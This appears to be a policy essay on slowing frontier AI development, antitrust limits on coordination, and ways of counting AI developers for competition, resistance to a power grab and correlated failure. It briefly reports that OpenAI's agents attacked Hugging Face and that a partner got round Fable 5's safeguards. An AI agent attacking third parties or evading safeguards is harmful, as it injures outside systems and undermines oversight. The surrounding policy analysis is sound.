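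In November Anthropic showed that it could still slow down alone. It postponed *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, for its next model until at least January, though its rivals had not agreed to do the same. The Business Times reports in *‘Beyond our control’* that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Smaller research projects continued and will recover some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

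The delay doesn't contradict the February policy. In September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had described Anthropic as winning the race, and a company in front can more easily accept a six-week delay. The delay is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if it were behind, or if its safeguards needed another year.

### Proposals to slow down together

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development, because every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The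 blogger Zvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he argued that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models, and proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress.
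3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. This step lets each company keep making its own decisions, while the second deliberately makes their decisions less independent.

The evaluators need independence too. Amodei gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as an example. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, replied in a post that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff" (reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Even an evaluator with no such ties could become a common cause of failure if every developer relied on it, as several relied on Irregular.

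Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk endorsed the call too, but doubted that research would slow and suggested that companies might instead keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Mark Zuckerberg did not endorse it. He argued that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models because people won't buy a dangerous product, Clubic reports in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

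On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. The accord is voluntary, and none of these measures limits how fast a company trains its models. Amodei later asked for a law that would, among other things, stop developers from using their latest models to train new ones for 60 to 90 days and let the government halt a model that was too dangerous.

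A law would cover companies that refuse to join an agreement, and their refusal could matter a great deal. Suppose slowing down cuts a developer's yearly chance of causing a disaster from 5% to 1%.

| Who slows down | Chance of at least one disaster |
| --- | --- |
| None of the five | 23% |
| One | 19% |
| Four | 9% |
| Four, and the fifth becomes twice as risky | 14% |
| All five | 5% |

In this example, one developer acting alone achieves little, while four achieve most of what five would. But if the fifth took advantage of the others' restraint by gaining customers and hurrying, it could undo about a third of the benefit.

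### What competition law allows

The American ban on agreements that restrain trade is an obstacle to the second step. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the *rule of reason*, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal *per se*, so the court won't consider the companies' reasons. Agreements to limit output are usually illegal per se, and a promise to delay new models looks very much like one.

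Felstead explains that legal risk rises with the level of commitment. A developer that pauses on its own has made no agreement, so it runs little risk. Developers could sign separate contracts with one auditor, which would tell them all to pause when one company's model failed a test. That would be easier to defend than a formal agreement among the companies, but one company's failure would still restrict its rivals' output. A formal agreement is the riskiest option. Verification and penalties would make it more trustworthy, but would also make its existence easier to prove in court.

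A good motive may not make an agreement between competitors lawful. An engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous work. The US Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition produces better results. But David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that AI agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful when they support a legitimate joint effort, according to Clubic.

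The carmakers Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen legally worked together on technology to clean diesel exhaust, but they also agreed not to clean it better than the law required. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million, and spared Daimler because it had revealed the agreement. AI developers could make the same mistake if they treated a common safety standard as a maximum.

Under American antitrust law, a company can't conspire with itself, so a merged developer could order all its teams to slow down, while five separate companies might break the law by agreeing to the same delay. The merger itself would still have to pass review.

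### Has anyone granted an exemption?

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. But Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could discuss safety without a waiver and had been doing so for weeks, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express.

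American officials were mostly unsympathetic. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an exemption at the same time. Stanley Woodward, who then led the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law left room for safety work and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

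Companies lack up-to-date official guidance. The government withdrew its guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. It had not replaced them when aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* was written, after a public consultation closed in May 2026. An antitrust exemption was still only a proposal in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published competition experts' views. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance, such as a letter in which the Justice Department states whether it would challenge a particular plan. One expert pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for standards that harmed competition.

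A letter of that kind couldn't remove all the legal risk, because states and private companies can also sue, and a private plaintiff that wins can collect three times its losses. At least one lawsuit has already accused leading AI developers of coordinating to slow progress, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

### Who would gain from a slowdown?

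Critics on the left and right suspect that coordination would protect the leading companies. Sacks said that OpenAI and Anthropic had a duopoly, could slow down without anyone's permission, and wanted to form a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a small group of companies writing the rules for such an important technology under a waiver.

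How a limit on AI development affects competition between developers depends on the kind of limit. If every developer stops for six weeks, a company that was three months ahead stays three months ahead. If only models above a certain capability have to wait, smaller developers can keep improving theirs and may catch up. Fixed costs favour large companies. A $100 million audit would equal about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but might exceed everything a new developer had raised.

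Sacks's advice to go ahead also has a weakness. A company that slows down alone bears the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit of the lower risk. He argued that lawsuits and disappointed customers already punish companies for unsafe models. That is partly true, but a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its value. Anthropic's delay is some evidence that its concern is sincere, but weaker evidence that restraint is expensive, because its shares rose more than 10% on the day of the announcement. They had fallen the week before, though, and other news may have contributed to the rise.

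### Could developers agree on safety and nothing else?

Developers can share some information without coordinating their businesses. In 2014 US authorities said that companies could usually exchange technical details of cyberattacks, as long as they did not share prices, output or business plans. The same approach could cover new jailbreaks, accidents during testing and ways of detecting hidden aims in models. Developers could send reports to a third party that removed commercial details, and keep sales staff out of any meetings.

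The speed of development is much harder to separate from business. Customers pay for newer models, so an agreement about when to train them also affects what companies can sell and how much they can charge. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, contrasts a joint promise to slow development with a plan in which companies fund safety research together but set their own timetables. The joint research would be much easier to defend in court, but it would do nothing to stop a race.

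A law could set the limit instead, as Felstead suggests. Each company would obey the same rule without negotiating with its rivals, and would still choose its own prices, customers and managers. But a president who could halt any model would have another way to pressure every American developer at once. Courts could limit that power if developers could challenge an order quickly. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, a judge suspended the broadest measures after about four weeks. A mistaken halt of that length would be shorter than the delay Anthropic chose for itself in November.

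## Why can one count of projects not serve all three purposes?

The eight developers in the earlier table are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral. All eight count as competitors, but only three count as checks on a US president. Together, the eight may protect against shared failures only about as well as two independent developers would, and that figure changes with the kind of failure.

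### Counting for competition

For this purpose, two developers are separate if different people set their prices. No one sets prices for more than one of the eight, so the count is eight.

OpenAI made a fivefold price cut in July, and Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20% in September, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. One would expect such cuts from sellers who decide separately, though the timing doesn't prove that one cut caused the other.

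Google's stake in Anthropic weakens the rivalry slightly. In the simple model used earlier, the price with N firms and one stake of size s is 1 / (N + 1 − s), which is also the price that N − s fully separate firms would charge. With a stake of 13.4%, the figure in Anthropic's final prospectus, the eight developers behave like

8 − 0.134 ≈ 7.87

separate ones. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a contract caps Google's stake at 15%, so on this measure Google's shares in Anthropic can't remove more than 0.15 of a competitor. Google's stake in SpaceX, xAI's parent, removes a little more. The model treats all developers as equally large, so these figures are only a guide.

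Google also gains from Anthropic's sales in ways that don't depend on owning shares. Cloud companies keep a commission when customers buy Claude through them. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) estimates it at about 16 cents per dollar for Amazon and Google in 2025. So if a customer drops Google's model and buys Claude on Google's cloud, Google still keeps some of the money. Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first three quarters of 2026, according to Clubic's *Google et Amazon vont détenir près d'un tiers d'Anthropic*. Reuters adds that the cloud companies can see Anthropic's prices and contract terms, which could help a rival decide how far to cut its own prices.

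Eight is too low a count of sellers for some customers. The Chinese developer Moonshot isn't among the eight, but it sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro model at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Other companies can also run open-weight models and set their own prices for access. Vercel, a platform for software developers, reported that open models handled more than half of its text traffic in August, up from 13% in April, though Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Customers with routine tasks seem to have many sellers to choose from, while those who need the most capable models have fewer.

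### Counting for a power grab

The number of developers that could resist an attempt to take power depends on who is making it. The count excludes every developer that this person runs, can compel or can cut off. The table covers the powers of a position, whoever holds it.

| Who is trying | Developers in the group | Developers outside it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The US president | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI | 3 |
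| The head of OpenAI | OpenAI | 7 |
| The head of SpaceX | xAI, and possibly Anthropic | 6 or 7 |
| Whoever controls TSMC, in the first weeks | None | 8 |
| Whoever controls TSMC, after several years | All except DeepSeek and Alibaba | 2 |

The US government can restrict who uses an American developer's models. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, away from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

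The department lifted the controls on 30 June. In the meantime, OpenAI had complied with a similar request to limit its GPT-5.6 launch to a small group of partners, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). The government cited national security and was not attempting a power grab, but someone attempting one could use the same powers.

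The September appeals ruling on the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic supports the same conclusion. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the same law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral are outside a US president's direct control, but that is only one of the four conditions for acting as a check. They would also have to learn of the attempt, have capable enough AI and be willing to resist. So at most three of the eight would resist, and the real number may be zero.

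The head of SpaceX is a harder case because SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that Elon Musk wrote in May that SpaceX could take back this capacity if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. The formal press release contained no such clause. If SpaceX did so, seven developers would remain outside the group if Anthropic could carry on with chips from Amazon and Google, though Anthropic would be weaker than before, and six would remain if it couldn't.

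How many developers a chip manufacturer could stop depends on how much time passes. TSMC can stop making new chips but can't take back those already in data centres, so at first all eight developers could keep working. After several years, their chips would be old and many would have broken, though DeepSeek and Alibaba could replace some of theirs with chips made in China. The count can therefore differ between a coup that takes a weekend and one that takes five years, even if the same person is behind both.

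### Counting for correlated failure

Counting works only if any two things are either the same or different, but similarity between models is a matter of degree. In the study by Tieman and Markou, the compression distance between two models' answers ranged from 0.484 to 0.859 before the correction for character frequency. A whole-number count requires a cut-off in that range, and a different cut-off would give a different count.

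Even with an agreed cut-off, there may be no consistent way to say whether three models count as one, two or three distinct models. Suppose models count as the same if their distance is below 0.6. Models A and B are 0.55 apart, B and C are also 0.55 apart, and A and C are 0.7 apart. Then A is the same as B, and B is the same as C, but A is different from C.

Which models seem different also depends on what is compared. Tieman and Markou measured how much models differed in what their answers meant and in how they wrote. Pairs whose answers differed most in meaning had almost the same excess shared error as pairs whose answers differed least (0.139 against 0.141). A buyer who chose models for their different opinions might therefore get almost no extra protection against shared errors. Differences in writing predicted fewer shared errors, but much more strongly on some exams than on others.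 The correlation was −0.452 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, which was about twice as strong as the average across all ten exams.

They conclude that diversity has to be defined by what it is meant to protect. They borrow the idea of *response diversity* from ecology, where it means that species doing the same job react differently to a disturbance. If a field has two kinds of bee and both die in a drought, the second kind hasn't protected the crop against drought, though it might have protected it against a disease.

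A fraction can describe models better than a whole number can. If each system fails with probability p, then k fully independent systems all fail with probability pᵏ. Setting this equal to the real chance that all the systems fail gives an *effective number* of independent systems:

k = ln P(all fail) / ln p

In the beta-factor model, with a fraction b of failures shared, the chance that a large group all fails is close to b × p. The effective number is then

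k ≈ 1 + ln b / ln p

The number of developers has dropped out of the formula. The table gives the results for eight developers.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Each system fails 10% of the time | Each system fails 1% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 1.3 |

If even one in a hundred failures is common to all eight systems, they are equivalent to at most three independent ones. The effective number can also mislead, because it falls as the systems become more reliable. With a tenth of failures shared, the systems in the right-hand column have a lower effective number than those in the left-hand column but are safer, because all eight fail together 0.1% of the time rather than 1%.

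Nobody has measured b for these eight developers, and it would differ by type of failure. A fault in Irregular's test environment affected OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A power cut at Colossus 2 could affect xAI and Anthropic. A false claim repeated across the web could mislead all eight companies' models but wouldn't take any of them offline.

### Five events and three counts

The events in this table are invented. The middle column uses the US president as the person seizing power.

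| Event | Price-setters (now 8) | Outside a US president's reach (now 3) | Chance of failing together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta and xAI merge | 7 | 3 | Little change at first |
| Google buys a 10% non-voting stake in Mistral | 8, but they compete slightly less | 3 | No direct change |
| DeepSeek distils an American model | 8, with one stronger | 3, with one more capable | Higher |
| Meta and Mistral move to Microsoft's cloud | 8, with less room to expand if chips are short | 2 | Higher for outages, unchanged for wrong answers |
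| A new Indian developer builds on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen | 9 | 4 | Barely lower |

The merger would leave one fewer company setting prices. A US president could already compel both companies, so the number of developers he cannot compel would stay at three, but the head of OpenAI would face six developers that could resist instead of seven. The merger would not immediately make the two companies' models more alike, but they would become more alike if the merged company stopped training one of them or trained both on the same data.

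Google's purchase leaves Mistral's managers in charge of its prices, but the competition model above would count the stake as the loss of a tenth of a competitor. The purchase gives American officials no new authority over Mistral, as long as no supply contract comes with the money. It doesn't directly change the mistakes Mistral's models make, but Mistral could spend the money on new training data of its own, and its models might then share fewer mistakes with its rivals' models. The same stake could therefore weaken competition and reduce correlated failure.

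Distillation has opposite effects on different risks. If DeepSeek distills an American model into a good, cheap copy, customers gain a closer substitute for the original. DeepSeek would also be better equipped to resist an American president, since he couldn't make it give back what it had learned. But the copy would probably repeat some of the original's mistakes, so a hospital that used one model to check the other would be less safe than before. A government that banned distillation might therefore make models' failures more varied, while raising prices and leaving fewer developers in control of the strongest AI.

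Sharing Microsoft's cloud would not change who sets Meta's or Mistral's prices. If the cloud were short of chips, neither developer could take on many of the other's customers, but if it had plenty, both might expand faster than they could alone. An American president could now reach Mistral by giving Microsoft an order, leaving only DeepSeek and Alibaba out of reach. A fault at Microsoft could also take Meta and Mistral offline together, though their models' answers would differ as much as before.

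The Indian developer sets its own prices, so it is a ninth competitor. It is also a fourth developer outside a US president's control, if it owns its chips or rents them from a company the president can't compel. Alibaba couldn't easily stop it, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep using it. Adding another system can't make it more likely that *every* system fails, but a near-copy of Qwen would make total failure only slightly less likely. A near-copy could do harm where models vote. If Qwen votes with two other developers' models and a second version of Qwen replaces one of them, a mistake that both Qwen versions make becomes the majority's answer.

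### How the risks combine

Each purpose requires something different from the developers. Competitive pricing requires several rivals at once, each able to serve customers who leave the others. A check on a power grab requires at least one developer that is able, willing and free to resist. Protection against correlated failure requires at least one system that works when the others fail, and a user who can tell which system still works.

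The requirements for a power grab and for correlated failure look alike, because one good developer can be enough in either case:

P(at least one resists) = 1 − P(none resists)

P(at least one works) = 1 − P(all fail)

One count cannot serve both purposes, because the events that disable every developer are different for each. A legal order can stop five American companies from resisting even if their models have nothing in common. A mistake in shared training data can cause errors in models from five countries, and no government could correct all of those models with an order.

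No formula for a single number can serve all three purposes, as a comparison of two imaginary industries shows. In one, six developers in six countries all adapt the same open-weight model. In the other, three developers in one country train models on different data with different methods. The first industry offers more competition and more protection against any one head of government, but its developers are more likely to fail together. A single number has to rank one industry above the other or rate them equal, and any of these results will be wrong for at least one purpose. Averaging the three counts doesn't help, since the result is still one number.

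### The case for a single count

A plain count of developers has advantages. Anyone can check it against a list of companies, whereas the other counts depend on contracts and training records that are mostly secret. It also requires little judgement, so companies' lawyers and lobbyists have less to dispute. A government that could choose its own weights for chips, contracts and ancestry might choose them to benefit a company it favoured.

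Competition authorities already use simple numbers to decide where to look. Under the American merger guidelines of 2023, authorities presume that a merger is harmful if, among other tests, it leaves a market's concentration index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100 points. The companies can then try to rebut that presumption. Eight equal developers would have an index of 8 × 12.5² = 1,250, and a merger of two would raise it to about 1,563. That merger would not trigger the presumption, even though the rise is well over 100 points. Such a rule is useful because it is quick and an official who has doubts can still investigate.

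The count can stay the same while the danger changes. There were eight developers on both 11 and 13 June 2026, although between those dates one government letter had led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all its customers. A list of companies would also not show how the order came about. NDTV Profit reports that, according to the government, a trusted partner had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and that CNN identified the partner as Amazon. Amazon also sells competing models, but a responsible partner should report a flaw, so this isn't evidence of a bad motive. Still, a company with no vote at Anthropic apparently had information that could lead to a shutdown.

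A plain count is also easy to manipulate. A company could split its laboratory into two subsidiaries and be counted twice if nobody checked who controlled them. A government could pay ten start-ups to adapt the same open-weight model and claim ten new national developers. Preventing this requires rules about who controls each project and which model it is built on, and applying those rules requires the judgement that a plain count was supposed to avoid.

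### Using the lowest of the three

A cautious official might calculate all three numbers and act on the lowest. The official would then not be reassured by a count of eight for one purpose when the count for another is only two. This makes some sense for someone who doesn't know which danger will come first.

The lowest count would nearly always be the one for correlated failure, so it would hardly change when the others did. If all five American developers merged, the number of price-setters would fall from eight to four. But if each system fails 10% of the time and a tenth of failures are shared, the effective number of systems would stay at 2.0. An authority that looked only at the lowest count would see no reason to object to the merger.

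The three counts also use different units. In the study of small towns, most of the benefit of competition had arrived by the third to fifth firm, so three price-setters might be nearly enough. Three developers outside a president's reach could still provide no check if none were willing to act. An effective number of two could be excellent for a translation service but far too low for a system that controls a power station. When a single failure is enough to cause the harm, a low effective number doesn't mean more danger.

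### What a merger authority should ask

A merger authority should ask who will set each developer's prices after the deal, and how much the buyer would earn from customers it lost to the other company. Those earnings should include resale commissions as well as returns on its shares. Google, for example, earns a commission when it sells Claude through its cloud and also benefits as a shareholder in Anthropic. The authority should also find out whether the remaining rivals have enough spare chips to serve customers who want to leave, and whether the buyer will see a competitor's prices or plans.

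A competition authority should not try to decide whether a merger makes a coup easier, unless the law gives it that task. Its staff are experts on markets, and a president with bad intentions could misuse a general power to block deals in the name of democracy. Legislators can consider the risk of a coup separately, and can require a second review by a body the president doesn't control.

### What a government buying AI should ask

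A government buyer should trace every product to the model it runs on, since different contractors may have used the same one. The buyer also needs to know which companies could switch the products off and how long each product would take to replace, because a second supplier that needs six months to take over is little help in an emergency. When the Defense Department excluded Claude, it gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

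The most important question is who within the government controls the systems. Davidson and colleagues recommend that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Buying from four developers doesn't meet that standard if one commander controls all four companies' robots. Officials who answer to that commander shouldn't check this themselves, so the legislature or an independent auditor should see the contracts and the chain of command.

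### What a safety regulator should ask

A safety regulator should start with a particular failure and ask whether one developer could cause the harm alone. If so, as with the theft of a dangerous model, it should focus mostly on the developers with the worst security. It would then use the number of developers mainly to work out how many places it has to inspect.

If the harm occurs only when several systems fail together, the regulator needs information that no developer can produce alone. It could test every model on the same difficult cases and record which models fail on the same ones. It could also require each developer to disclose, in confidence, its base models, data contractors, testing firms and data centres. If four developers used the same testing firm, moving one of them to another firm might reduce the risk more than licensing a ninth developer.
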